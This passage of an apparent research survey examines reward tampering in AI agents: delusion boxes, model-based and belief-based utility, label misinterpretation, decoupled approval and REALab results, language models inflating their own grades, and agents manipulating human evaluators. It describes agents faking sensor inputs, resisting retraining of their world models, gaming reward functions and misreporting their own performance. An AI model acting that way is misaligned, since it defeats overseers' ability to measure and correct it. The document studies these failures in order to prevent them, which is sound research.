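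Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine wouldn't prevent an agent from using the box. They also point out that a deluded reinforcement learner can replace only the reward in its input and keep the rest of the information, whereas the goal-seeking and predicting agents have to overwrite their view of the world. Everitt and colleagues draw a related conclusion about sensors. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, covering the lens deprives the agent of information it may need, which gives it some reason not to. Giving the reward function its own camera removes that reason.

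### Utility defined on a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes that an artificial agent could avoid delusion as people do, by applying its utility function to what it has inferred about the world. Hibbard can't see or hear his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and is content, because he cares about the dogs themselves and not about seeing them. A film of happy dogs wouldn't change his view of how they are, because he knows it is a film.

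The agent first looks for a program that explains its history $h$ of actions and observations. It chooses

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

Here $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that the program $q$ would produce the observations in $h$ in response to the actions in $h$. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise produces the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The prior $\rho(q)$ gives shorter programs more weight, for instance $2^{-|q|}$ for a program of length $|q|$.

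The chosen program has internal states, which may stand for things the agent never observes directly. The designer defines a utility $u_q(h,z)$ that depends on a sequence $z$ of these states. Since the agent doesn't know for certain which sequence occurred, it takes an average weighted by probability:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

To evaluate a plan, the agent uses the same program to predict what it would observe, adds the planned actions and predicted observations to its history, and calculates $u$ for the resulting history. The actions matter because they affect how the observations should be interpreted. If the agent sees a diamond right after taping a picture of one to its lens, the observation is very weak evidence that there is a diamond.

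Suppose the agent's utility is the probability it assigns to a diamond being in the goal area, currently 0.3. Pushing a diamond in raises the probability to nearly 1. Taping a picture of a diamond to the camera lens leaves it at 0.3, because the agent's model attributes the image to the picture. Looking at the goal area doesn't raise it on average either, since the agent has a 0.3 chance of finding a diamond and a 0.7 chance of finding none. The agent can therefore raise its expected utility only by changing where the diamonds are.

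The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes that the designer write a description that the agent later matches to something in the model. For example, if the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, the agent must work out which parts of its model represent John Smith and his health. If the description fits nothing or several things, the agent fails or has to keep exploring. The method can't work if the designer knows nothing about the environment, but Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world.

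### A worked example

The simpler of Hibbard's two examples has a hidden variable $s$ that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps, and then the environment picks a new value at random. At each step the agent guesses the next value of $s$ and scores 1 if the guess is right. The agent normally observes $s$, but it can turn on a delusion box and choose what it observes instead.

The agent spends a training period learning how this environment works. If it turns the box on for a step or two and then off, its observation usually returns to its earlier value. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so the model needs a separate variable for $s$. The utility function's description, "the environment variable that is observed", can then match $s$ rather than the observation.

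With the box off, the agent guesses correctly on three of every four steps and has an even chance on the other, when the value is new, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps the box on, it can't find out what $s$ is and averages 0.5. An agent that scored 1 whenever its guess matched the *observation* would prefer to keep the box on, since it could make the box display its guess.

| What the guess has to match | Average with the box off | Average with the box on |
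|---|---|---|
| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The variable in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The example is not fully conclusive, because the agent only needs to see $s$ once after each change and could turn the box on for the other three steps without doing any worse. It is indifferent between turning the box on for those steps and leaving it off. Hibbard's other example removes this indifference by adding a 1% chance at every step that the hidden sequence breaks. The agent is then right 99% of the time if it keeps watching and 50% if it doesn't. Hibbard (2014) adds in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that even one step of delusion then makes the agent's estimates slightly worse.

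In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard concludes that such agents avoid delusion because they need accurate estimates to score well. This reason disappears in a deterministic environment that the agent has fully learned, where further observation adds nothing. Hibbard replies that our universe is not deterministic. But an agent that no longer needs to observe still gains nothing from a fake observation, so it has no incentive to tamper either way. It does lose its reason to keep its sensors working. Hibbard also acknowledges that he supports the method with examples rather than a proof about a broad class of agents.

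### Belief-based rewards and a changing model

Everitt and colleagues analyze a more general version of Hibbard's proposal, in which the reward is a function of the agent's belief state, $R(B_t;\Theta)$, so observations affect the reward only through the agent's beliefs. The belief state $B_t$ is the information that the agent's predictive model has retained from its history. It may be a list of probabilities for different states of the world, or the internal state of a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next.

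The predictive model can also change, because an agent usually keeps learning. Suppose the reward function returns the first number in the belief state, which represents the probability that a diamond is in the goal area. An agent that is 90% sure the diamond is there has the belief state (0.9, 0.1) and receives a reward of 0.9. After further training, the model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The reward then drops to 0.1, even though neither the grid nor the reward function has changed, and the agent can now increase it by pushing the diamond out of the goal area.

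A TI-considering agent, which takes such later reversals into account, may try to keep its predictive model as it is. The diagram shows this as the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta^{PM}_2 \to A_2 \to B^1_3 \to R^1_3,$$

where $\Theta^{PM}_2$ is the predictive model at step 2 and $B^1_3$ is the belief state that the model from step 1 would produce at step 3. The agent could also let the model change and adjust the reward function to match. If it can't do that, it has a reason to resist training that would give it a more accurate picture of the world.

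Hibbard describes a similar conflict over the utility function. The designers would want the agent to recompute the function as its model of the world improves, but an agent that maximizes the current version may score better by removing the instruction to recompute.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present model would choose all its later actions, so it doesn't resist changes to that model. Everitt and colleagues show that it has no instrumental goal to influence the predictive model if the reward function is fixed, the model affects the world only through the agent's actions, and the agent doesn't plan to treat later versions of the model as evidence about the world. If these assumptions hold, an agent that combines this design with TI-ignoring use of the present reward function has no incentive for reward-function tampering or input tampering.

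The agent will still start pushing diamonds out of the goal area if its beliefs change format. One remedy is to refit the reward function whenever the model changes. *Stable Pointers to Value II* suggests this for a goal learned from labelled examples, since the system can translate the old examples into the new model and relearn the goal from them. This works only as well as the examples define the goal.

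Belief states can also leave out the information that the reward should depend on. Training a model to predict future observations encourages it to track diamonds only if some future observation might reveal them. In the grid with the taped lens, a fifth fake diamond clears all the fakes away, so the agent may later see the real tiles, and remembering what is on them improves the model's predictions. If the fakes were permanent, a model could predict the images perfectly without representing the diamonds, and a reward function defined on that model's beliefs could not depend on them.

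Everitt and colleagues mention another solution, making the reward depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function that gives reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. In the grid, it would reward the agent for going one step up, one step to the right and then standing still. This proves that a suitable history-based function exists, but a designer who knew the right policy could program the policy directly. A more useful function would detect success however the agent achieved it, which is difficult if the agent can influence the evidence. A belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarizes, so history-based rewards can handle every task that belief-based rewards can, though belief-based rewards may be easier to design.

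### Whether the proxy stays the same

A belief-based agent needs a new rule for valuing diamonds and rocks, because a program that counts diamonds in images can't take belief states as input. The designer has to write or train one that can, and the new program is better than the old one, since it doesn't count a picture of a diamond as a diamond. This weakens the removability argument's claim that these designs leave the proxy as badly specified as before. That claim was plausible for the current-reward-function agent, which keeps the same rule.

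A defender of the argument could reply that the designer's idea of what is valuable hasn't improved. That seems right, because if the old program rewarded rocks by mistake, the new one may too, and the agent will then deliver real rocks. But a reward function must also recognize the things it rewards, and belief-based rewards prevent input tampering by improving that recognition.

*Environmental goals*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains why recognition is so important. In its example, a designer wants an apricot on a plate, and an observer presses a reward button when they see one. The agent could make a fake apricot, take over the button, or interfere with the signal from the button. If the designer adds a second signal to report interference, the agent can interfere with that one too. The designer would prefer an agent whose goal is about the apricot.

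On that page, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, contrasts an agent that has a goal about apricots with one that has merely learned not to tamper. He would be more hopeful that the first agent would keep providing apricots if a stranger started interfering with the reward button. This is an advantage of Hibbard's approach, but it comes from giving the agent a better goal.

According to Everitt and colleagues, belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function can determine from the agent's beliefs whether the agent has completed the task. Otherwise the agent may be able to game the reward by entering belief states that the function misclassifies. For example, a large first number in the belief state might usually mean that a diamond is in the goal area, but the network might also produce one when the agent stands in a dark corner. An agent that stands there knows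 that it is in a corner, its camera works, and nobody has altered the reward function. The agent is still rewarded, because the function misclassifies its accurate belief as a belief that the diamond is in the goal area.

Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent has no reason to scramble its own predictive model, so the relationship between the world and the agent's beliefs should be stable. Designers could therefore, in principle, learn to interpret those beliefs. That would be a considerable improvement on relying on images that the agent can fake, but designers would still have to work out what the beliefs mean.

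### The labelling problem

The obvious way to teach a reward function to recognize something is to show it labelled examples. *Stable Pointers to Value II* considers a system that learns to build bridges from scenes that people have labelled as bridge-building or not. If the system learns to classify camera images, it may play a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The trainers can label examples of this trick as negative, but, as with punishing tampering, they can't anticipate every trick.

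Demski then considers a system like Hibbard's, which learns a model of the world simply by trying to predict well, and separately learns which situations in that model count as building a bridge. Such a system might reject a trick it has never seen before for the right reason, which is that the trick doesn't involve building a bridge.

But the examples could also be interpreted as defining "building a bridge" to mean "a situation that people labelled as building a bridge when they trained this system". This interpretation fits the labels at least as well as the intended one, because it is about the labels. The trainers can't rule it out with negative examples, because a scene they label as negative is not one they labelled as positive, so the wrong interpretation also classifies it correctly. To separate the two interpretations, they would have to label the same scene as both positive and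 negative.

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* argues that the wrong interpretation often fits the labels better than the intended one. In its example, one person puts strawberries and other objects on a pedestal, and a second person presses a button on seeing a strawberry. The chain of causes runs from the strawberry through the second person's judgment to the button. If the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button for a scarf, no concept of strawberries can explain that label, but a concept of whatever gets the button pressed can. Concepts later in the chain account for everything before them, including both the strawberries and the mistakes.

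If the labels contain no mistakes and strawberries are the simpler concept, a preference for simple explanations favours real strawberries. But each mistake is evidence against the simpler concept, and this evidence adds up. Suppose 1% of 10,000 labels are wrong. A hypothesis that treats these errors as random noise assigns the labels a probability of about $2^{-808}$, whereas one that predicts every label, including the wrong ones, assigns them a probability of 1. With Hibbard's prior of $2^{-|q|}$, the second hypothesis can be about 800 bits longer, or roughly 100 characters of text, and still be more probable. Real errors won't all be predictable, but an agent that models the world well already has a model of the people in it, so the extra description could be short.

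The agent's own experiments may make the problem worse. If it makes a convincing plastic strawberry or presses the button itself, it gets a positive label, which confirms that the label depends on the button press rather than on a real strawberry. The problem may also appear late. A system that understands strawberries but not people will first learn something close to the right concept, and may replace it only after it learns enough psychology to predict who presses the button and why.

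An agent with the wrong concept could use a model-based utility function exactly as Hibbard intended, without deceiving itself. Its model would correctly show that there is no strawberry on the pedestal and that the button is down. Its goal would be about the measuring device, which is part of the world and not one of the agent's observations.

*Stable Pointers to Value II* suggests getting feedback on the interpretations themselves. People could classify imaginary scenes, including bridge-building in worlds where nobody labels anything, which would distinguish building bridges from obtaining labels. But they would need to understand those scenes, and a system's learned model may be very hard to explain. Arbital considers having the system ask which interpretation people meant. The system would have to describe the alternatives in words, because trying them out would again favour the button.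 A more cautious system might repeat the approved examples as closely as possible, for example by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket.

One could also prevent the learned concept from referring to people or buttons, but the system might then learn some very complicated property of strawberries that amounts to a model of what fools people. According to Arbital, this doesn't make the problem hopeless, because a limit on the concept's complexity could prevent it. All these proposals are attempts to specify the goal better.

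### Easy and hard delusion boxes

Demski has suggested dividing the delusion-box problem, like the problem of wireheading, into an easy part and a hard part. The easy part is to stop an agent from using a box that it knows is a delusion box. A model-based utility function does this. When the agent plans, it doesn't expect to benefit from the box, and if it enters one by accident, it gets no reward as long as it realizes what has happened.

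The difficulty is that no agent has a perfect model of the world. Its model may wrongly represent some situations as success, and these act as delusion boxes even though nobody built them and the agent doesn't recognize them. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the method needs an accurate model, but replies that agents without one will have simpler and more serious failures, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair.

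The reply is partly right, since a capable agent will have to get most things right. But the two kinds of error differ, because nobody looks for pistols that resemble hair dryers. An agent that compares many plans and picks the one with the highest score does, in effect, look for situations that its model overrates, because plans that lead to them get high scores too. A more capable agent will probably have fewer such errors in its model, but it will also search through more plans.

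Input tampering therefore supports the removability argument less strongly than reward-function tampering does. An agent with belief-based rewards has no incentive to fake its observations if its model represents the task and its reward function interprets the model correctly. The second condition requires a good specification. The argument assumes that the proxy stays the same, which is true here only if "proxy" means the designer's ranking of outcomes and excludes the means of recognizing them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's broader sense of the term, the designer has replaced the proxy with a better one.

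## Judging an action other than the one taken

Current-reward-function agents and agents with belief-based rewards avoid tampering because of how they evaluate the futures they predict. Many agents don't predict futures. They act, receive a reward and become more likely to repeat whatever they did just before a high reward. If such an agent happens to tamper and its reward goes up, it will tamper more often, even though it never planned to.

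*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead changes how the agent learns. A supervisor judges an action that the agent may not have taken, and the agent uses the score only to adjust how often it chooses that action. This method, decoupled approval, does not change the supervisor's standards, and the agent can still tamper with the channel that carries the feedback.

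### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

The usual model of reinforcement learning delivers the reward straight to the agent. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, replace it with a corrupt-feedback decision process, in which the feedback can change on the way. In state $s$ the agent takes an action $a$ and sends the supervisor a query $k$. The supervisor's true answer is $\delta(s,k)$. Meanwhile the action moves the world to a new state $s'$, and what the agent receives is

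$$\tilde d = c(s',k,\delta(s,k)),$$

where $c$ is the corruption function. For a personal assistant, the query might ask whether the user would like it to send a certain email. Then $\delta$ is the user's honest opinion, and $c$ covers anything the assistant has done to that opinion or to the form on which the user records it. Because $c$ depends on the new state, an action can corrupt the feedback that follows it.

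The corruption function changes only the supervisor's answer, but it can also represent tampering with the process that produces the answer. An agent that rewrites its reward program may receive the same rewards as one that alters the program's output at every step, in which case both agents will learn the same things.

The process also includes a true reward function, which the agent never sees. Researchers use it to evaluate the agent, while the designer decides what feedback to train the agent on. In a forum post about this work, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues say that it is usually the wrong framing to reply that a tampering agent "maximized its given reward function". Such an agent has maximized the feedback it received, which may have little to do with the task.

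Kumar and colleagues distinguish secure feedback, which reaches the agent unchanged, from accurate feedback, which reflects what the designer wants. They link tampering to insecure feedback and gaming to inaccurate feedback, then assume the feedback is accurate in order to study tampering alone. Experiments that make this assumption start with a good proxy, so they can't test the removability argument's claim that tampering disappears while the proxy stays badly specified. The theory behind decoupled approval is more informative, since much of it holds for any $\delta$.

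### Approval in place of reward

Researchers have trained agents on human approval since at least 2008. Decoupled approval builds on one version of this idea, approval direction, which Uesato and colleagues credit to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. On Arbital, Christiano describes an approval-directed agent as one that takes whichever action its user would most approve of. A reward usually scores what has just happened, whereas approval scores an action by everything the overseer expects to follow from it. For example, a chess teacher might give full marks for sacrificing the queen to force checkmate, while a reward for captured pieces would count the move as a large loss. The rating can also be hypothetical. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* suggests using the rating the overseer would give with powerful computers, many assistants and hindsight.

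Because the supervisor has already looked ahead, the agent can choose the action with the highest expected approval now and give no weight to later scores. This alone removes some of the incentive to tamper. An agent that maximizes a long sum of rewards may cross the room to reach its reward machine, because it can get higher rewards afterwards. An agent that maximizes only its next score gains nothing by walking towards the machine. But if it is already next to the machine and can raise its next score by pushing a button, it has a reason to do so.

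Giving approval is much harder for the supervisor than giving reward. Counting the apples an agent has collected is easy, but judging whether a left turn will lead to more apples later requires a good understanding of the environment. A designer who switches from reward to approval therefore gives the agent better-informed feedback, which could explain any drop in tampering. The relevant comparison for the removability argument is between two agents with the same approval, one that gets feedback on the action it took and one that gets feedback on a different action.

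### Two draws from one policy

One way to protect approval would be to have the agent describe the action it was considering and act only after the supervisor had scored the description. The action couldn't corrupt the score because the score would come first. Uesato and colleagues regard this as impractical, since the agent would have to wait for a person at every step.

Decoupled approval achieves a similar effect without the wait. The agent's policy $\pi_\theta$ assigns a probability to each action available in state $s$. The agent draws an action $a$ from the policy and takes it. It then draws a query action $k$ from the same probabilities and asks the supervisor about $k$. The two may happen to be the same, but neither draw influences the other. When the score $\tilde d$ arrives, the agent updates the policy's parameters by

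$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)$ is the direction that makes $k$ more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. A high score makes $k$ more likely, whatever $a$ was. The ordinary, coupled algorithm uses the same formula with $k=a$.

Suppose that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback about every action. The amount, $c_{s'}$, can depend on the state that the agent has reached, so the agent receives $\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}$. Leaving out $\alpha$, the expected update is

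$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

The last term is a product of two expectations because $s'$ depends on $a$, and the agent drew $k$ independently of $a$. Its second factor is always zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(k\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k\mid s)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_k\pi_\theta(k\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

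Since probabilities sum to one, no change in the parameters can make every action more likely. If every query gets the same bonus, the updates it causes therefore cancel on average, leaving only the update from the true approval. In the coupled algorithm, the bonus depends on the same action that the score reinforces, so the two can't be averaged separately, and the algorithm reinforces tampering for the bonus it caused.

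The calculation does not require $\delta$ to be a good measure of anything. If the supervisor mistakenly prefers rocks to diamonds, the agent learns to deliver rocks, as it would with secure feedback. This supports the claim about an unimproved proxy more cleanly than the earlier designs do, because neither the designer nor the supervisor needs to know which actions tamper. But if the supervisor approves of a tampering action, perhaps because it looks like useful maintenance, the agent will learn to take that action.

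The removability argument also includes the claim that some designs leave no incentive to tamper, however capable the agent is. This is true under the theorem's assumptions, which allow a bonus of any size and an agent expert at obtaining it. But the assumptions limit how tampering can change the feedback. Some limit is unavoidable, because no algorithm could learn from feedback that always turned into the same constant. The result also concerns the average update. For neural networks, Uesato and colleagues can't prove that training ends with the best policy.

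### A button that adds ten points

A small example with numbers from Uesato and colleagues' appendix shows how the cancellation works. An agent can work, which merits a score of 1, or press a button, which merits 0. Pressing adds 10 to whatever feedback the supervisor gives next. Suppose that the agent currently works half the time and presses half the time, and that a single parameter $\theta$ controls its preference, with

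$$\pi_\theta(\text{work})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}.$$

At $\theta=0$ the gradient of the log-probability is $+0.5$ for work and $-0.5$ for press.

A coupled agent gets a score of 1 when it works and 10 when it presses, so it learns to press. A decoupled agent faces four equally likely cases. If it works and asks about working, the score is 1 and the push towards working is 0.5. If it works and asks about pressing, the score and the push are both 0. If it presses and asks about working, the score is 11 and the push is 5.5. If it presses and asks about pressing, the score is 10 and the push is −5. The average push is 0.25, the same as if the button did nothing. But some pushes are far from that average, so a big bonus makes learning noisier even when it doesn't bias it.

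| Feedback | Average score for work | Average score for press | Average push towards work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Coupled | 1 | 10 | −2.25 |
| Decoupled, pressing raises all feedback | 6 | 5 | +0.25 |
| Decoupled, pressing raises only feedback about pressing | 1 | 5 | −1 |

In the last row the button is more selective. It adds 10 only when the supervisor is judging the act of pressing. Working now always scores 1. If the agent presses with probability $p$, pressing scores $10p$ on average, so it wins whenever

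$$10p>1,$$

that is, whenever the agent presses more than a tenth of the time. Pressing then becomes more frequent, which raises its average score further. Below a tenth the process runs the other way, and the agent gradually gives up pressing. Where it ends up depends mostly on where it started.

Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing, and they acknowledge that the assumption of equal corruption is too strong for many real settings. One example might be an action that persuades the supervisor that similar actions are good. They suspect that decoupling may still prevent tampering if the agent is sufficiently unlikely to choose such an action at each step, which fits the example. But the threshold depends on the size of the bonus. If pressing added 1,000 instead of 10, an agent that pressed more than once in a thousand steps would learn to press. A more capable agent could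 presumably find larger bonuses and more selective ways of obtaining them, so in this case the protection weakens as capability grows. The claim about arbitrary capability therefore holds for decoupled approval only if selective corruption is impossible.

### Tampering without a causal path

The same example shows that decoupling can fail even when the button adds equally to all feedback. In the decoupled version of Q-learning, the agent moves its estimated score for the query action towards the feedback it receives. Uesato and colleagues found that the agent usually learned to press the button rather than work, even though its choice of query has no effect on the corruption.

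They trace this to changes in the policy during training. While the agent prefers pressing, it often presses and often asks about pressing, so most of the feedback about pressing includes the bonus. When the estimate for working rises above the estimate for pressing, the agent mostly works and asks about working, and the bonus disappears. The estimate for working then drops, and the agent goes back to pressing. Because the current policy affects both the action and the query, asking about pressing is correlated with receiving inflated feedback.

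Their remedy is to make each update larger in proportion to how unlikely the query was, so that asking about some actions more often doesn't make the agent update their estimates faster. They ran each algorithm 100 times from random starting estimates. With the correction, the agent favoured working at more than 80% of steps in 98 of the runs. This happened in 15 runs without the correction and in none with coupled Q-learning. Decoupled policy gradients, which need no such correction, passed the same test in 95% of runs.

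Both versions of decoupled Q-learning receive feedback from the same function, and in both the query has no causal path to the corruption. A causal influence diagram can show that an agent that maximizes the stated objective gains nothing by tampering, but it can't show that training will produce such an agent. The removability argument's claim about incentives therefore needs evidence about the learning algorithm as well as the objective, and some exists for decoupled approval.

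### Apples and movable blocks

In 2020 Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, a platform that simulates a three-dimensional world with physical objects. Feedback reaches the agent only through registers, each a pair of blocks whose distance apart represents a number. The agent can push or carry the blocks like any other object, which changes the number it receives. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later readings.

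In the main task, Unlock Door, small apples worth 1 point lie around a large room. Standing on a sensor opens a door to an apple worth 10, but collecting that apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to pick up the small apples first. The approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards but had not been trained to recognize tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the number in the register ever differed by more than 10 from the number the feedback function had written there.

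| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is probably how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate. The standard agent went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. Penalizing detected tampering didn't help. The agent found ways to move the blocks that the detector missed, and it tampered in 84% of episodes.

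Most of the improvement came before decoupling. Switching from ordinary rewards to coupled approval reduced tampering from 78% to 18%, and decoupling reduced it to 6%. The coupled agent didn't seek out the registers, but if it came across one on the way to an apple, it picked it up or threw it. Only the reduction from decoupling bears directly on the claim about an unimproved proxy, because the earlier one coincided with a change to much richer feedback. For Q-learning, decoupling roughly halved the tampering rate but didn't reduce it to the accidental level, possibly because the correction works less well with neural networks.

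These figures are averages over two training runs for most agents. The approval agents' tampering rates varied by less than three percentage points between runs, so the difference between 18% and 6% is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in return between 13.4 and 13.7 is too small to mean much. A separate test used 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and four actions. Decoupled policy gradients earned more than 80% of the approver's return in every problem, while the coupled version did so in 35% of them.

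The experiment could hardly have produced the case that the method handles worst, in which an agent permanently raises the feedback for particular actions. Kumar and colleagues point out that the blocks only allow an agent to shift all its feedback by a constant or to change a single reading. REALab doesn't strictly satisfy the theorem's assumption, so the results are some evidence that decoupling tolerates small violations of it. They are little evidence of how decoupling would work if an agent could make the feedback favour one action over the others.

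In another task, Seek-Avoid, the approver mattered more than decoupling. Uesato and colleagues used privileged access to the true rewards to penalize tampering while training the approver. Agents that then learned from its approval by policy gradients tampered in only 1% of episodes, whether coupled or decoupled. When the approver didn't account for tampering, its own policy tampered often, and so did the agents that learned from it. Decoupling can reduce tampering, but it isn't always enough. In this task, better feedback prevented tampering, and the removability argument associates that remedy with the other Goodhart effects.

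Standard agents still exploit unreliable feedback. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of some older grid problems. One, Tomato Watering, lets an agent make dry plants appear watered. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a true score of 3.41. Çağatan and Zhao consider this consistent with exploiting what the reward function observes. They didn't test decoupled feedback.

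### Language models that grade themselves

The simplest way for a language model to tamper with its reward is to set the reward directly. Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. In the control condition, the model only did the task, and its reward came from an external score. In a second condition, the model also graded its answer between 0 and 1, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In a third, the grade was the reward.

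If a model's reward is the grade it gives itself, a grade of 1 always earns more than an honest lower grade, however bad the answer is. The models learned to do this. On summarization, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarization, it reached about 0.92 when grades set the reward and about 0.55 when they didn't. On film reviews, it was only about 0.20 even when grades set the reward. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but kept an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can tamper and still do much of the task.

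The remaining 0.55 probably isn't a response to the reward. In that condition, the reward for an answer is the same whatever grade the model adds. Because training used a policy-gradient method, the average direct push on the grade is zero, for the same reason that a uniform bonus cancels in decoupled approval. Africa and Ting interpret the 0.55 as overconfidence. On arithmetic and film reviews, where right and wrong answers are clear, inflation without the incentive was close to zero or negative.

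The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary, and a good summary may share few words with the reference. Some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore come from comparing a grade for quality with a score for word overlap. The difference of 0.37 between the conditions isn't entirely due to higher grades. Accuracy was about 0.20 in the control condition. If it was similar when training ignored the grades, the average grade there was about 0.75. Counting the grades in training would then have raised them by about 0.2, and most of the remaining difference would come from worse summaries.

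The experiment supports the claim that designers can remove this incentive, at least for models of this size. It gives little evidence that they can do so without also improving the proxy, because it removed the incentive by replacing the model's self-evaluation with an external score. People often use self-evaluation because they have no external score. A better test would have kept the quality of the evaluation fixed, for example by rewarding the model with grades from a frozen copy of itself.

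More capable models may also have other incentives to inflate their grades. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation could do so to influence whether people deploy it, or which data they use to train it later. Cutting the connection between grade and reward wouldn't remove those incentives.

*DeepInnovator* (2026), which presents a method for training language models to develop research ideas, uses "decoupled" in another sense. One model comments on an idea and suggests improvements, while a separate reward model judges whether the revised idea is better. The agent therefore can't raise its reward by repeating phrases from the comments unless the reward model happens to score them highly. But its reward still depends on the idea it produced, so the feedback remains coupled in Uesato and colleagues' sense, and the agent can still exploit any weakness in the reward model.

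### Where accurate approval would come from

Decoupling protects a supervisor's approval, but the agent does its task well only if that approval is accurate. Decoupling also makes accurate approval harder to give, because the supervisor must work out what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action, instead of looking at what did happen. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking the supervisor about larger units of behaviour, such as where a robot should go instead of what its motors should do, and using AI systems to help. Larger actions are easier to judge, but each one is also more likely to include some tampering, which makes decoupling more important.

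People can't judge millions of actions, so designers would probably train a model to predict human approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests this with a related method that combines a short planning horizon with far-sighted approval. In a small grid, the agent has to put a ball in a box, but it can earn the reward twice by blocking a camera. The agent never exploited the camera with exact approval or with the best learned approval, but it did the intended task 99.9% of the time with exact approval and only 11.9% of the time with learned approval.

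Heath attributes the low figure to too little training. The run with learned approval lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the lack of tampering may only mean that the agent had learned very little. The result doesn't yet show whether learned approval is safe, and it illustrates why a low tampering rate means little without a measure of how well the agent did its task.

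A more ambitious design puts the supervisor's judgment inside the agent. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) starts from Demski's comparison between the easy and hard problems of wireheading. Judging plans by the present utility function removes the incentive to edit it, but an agent that maximizes a person's future approval may still manipulate the person. If the agent instead judged each plan by what the person would think of it now, a plan to brainwash them would score badly, because they would object to it beforehand.

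Unlike decoupled approval, this design changes how the agent evaluates futures. It resembles the current-reward-function agent but uses a person's present judgment instead of the present reward program. However, a computer can run a reward program but not a person's judgment. Byrnes estimates that a capable system might need billions or trillions of evaluations, so it would have to use a learned substitute for the person, which might disagree with the person in ways that matter. The substitute might also be unable to judge a plan that relies on science the person doesn't understand.

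Byrnes thinks human pride works roughly this way. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval but doesn't want to get it by deceiving him, because the Hugh Alex imagines while planning already disapproves of the deception. Byrnes notes that Alex might still deceive Hugh if other considerations were strong enough. The example suggests that an intelligent mind can work this way at least some of the time, but Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build such a system or whether the difficulties can be solved.

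In the comments, a reader asks what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. The same question applies to any learned substitute for the supervisor's approval. An agent that judges plans with such a substitute has no incentive to manipulate the real supervisor as long as the substitute detects manipulation and gives it a low score. If the substitute misses some forms of manipulation, the agent may choose them because they score well. The agent's incentive therefore depends on the quality of the substitute. Decoupled approval largely avoids this dependence by leaving the judgment with the supervisor and changing only what the agent learns from it.

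## When the evaluator is a person who can be influenced

A designer can give an agent a copy of a reward program but not a copy of a person's judgment, so an agent whose goal is to satisfy a particular person has to find out what satisfies them. It may find that the person is easier to change than the world. Demski's hard problem of wireheading is how to make the agent want to satisfy a human without giving it a reason to make the human easy to satisfy.

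Everitt equates Demski's easy problem with reward-function tampering and the hard problem with feedback tampering. The match is slightly inexact, because Everitt and colleagues count feedback tampering as a form of reward-function tampering. The easy problem then covers an agent editing the reward program itself, and input tampering falls under neither problem. The removability argument is that some designs leave an agent with no incentive to tamper, so it depends on solving both problems.

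### Steering the answers

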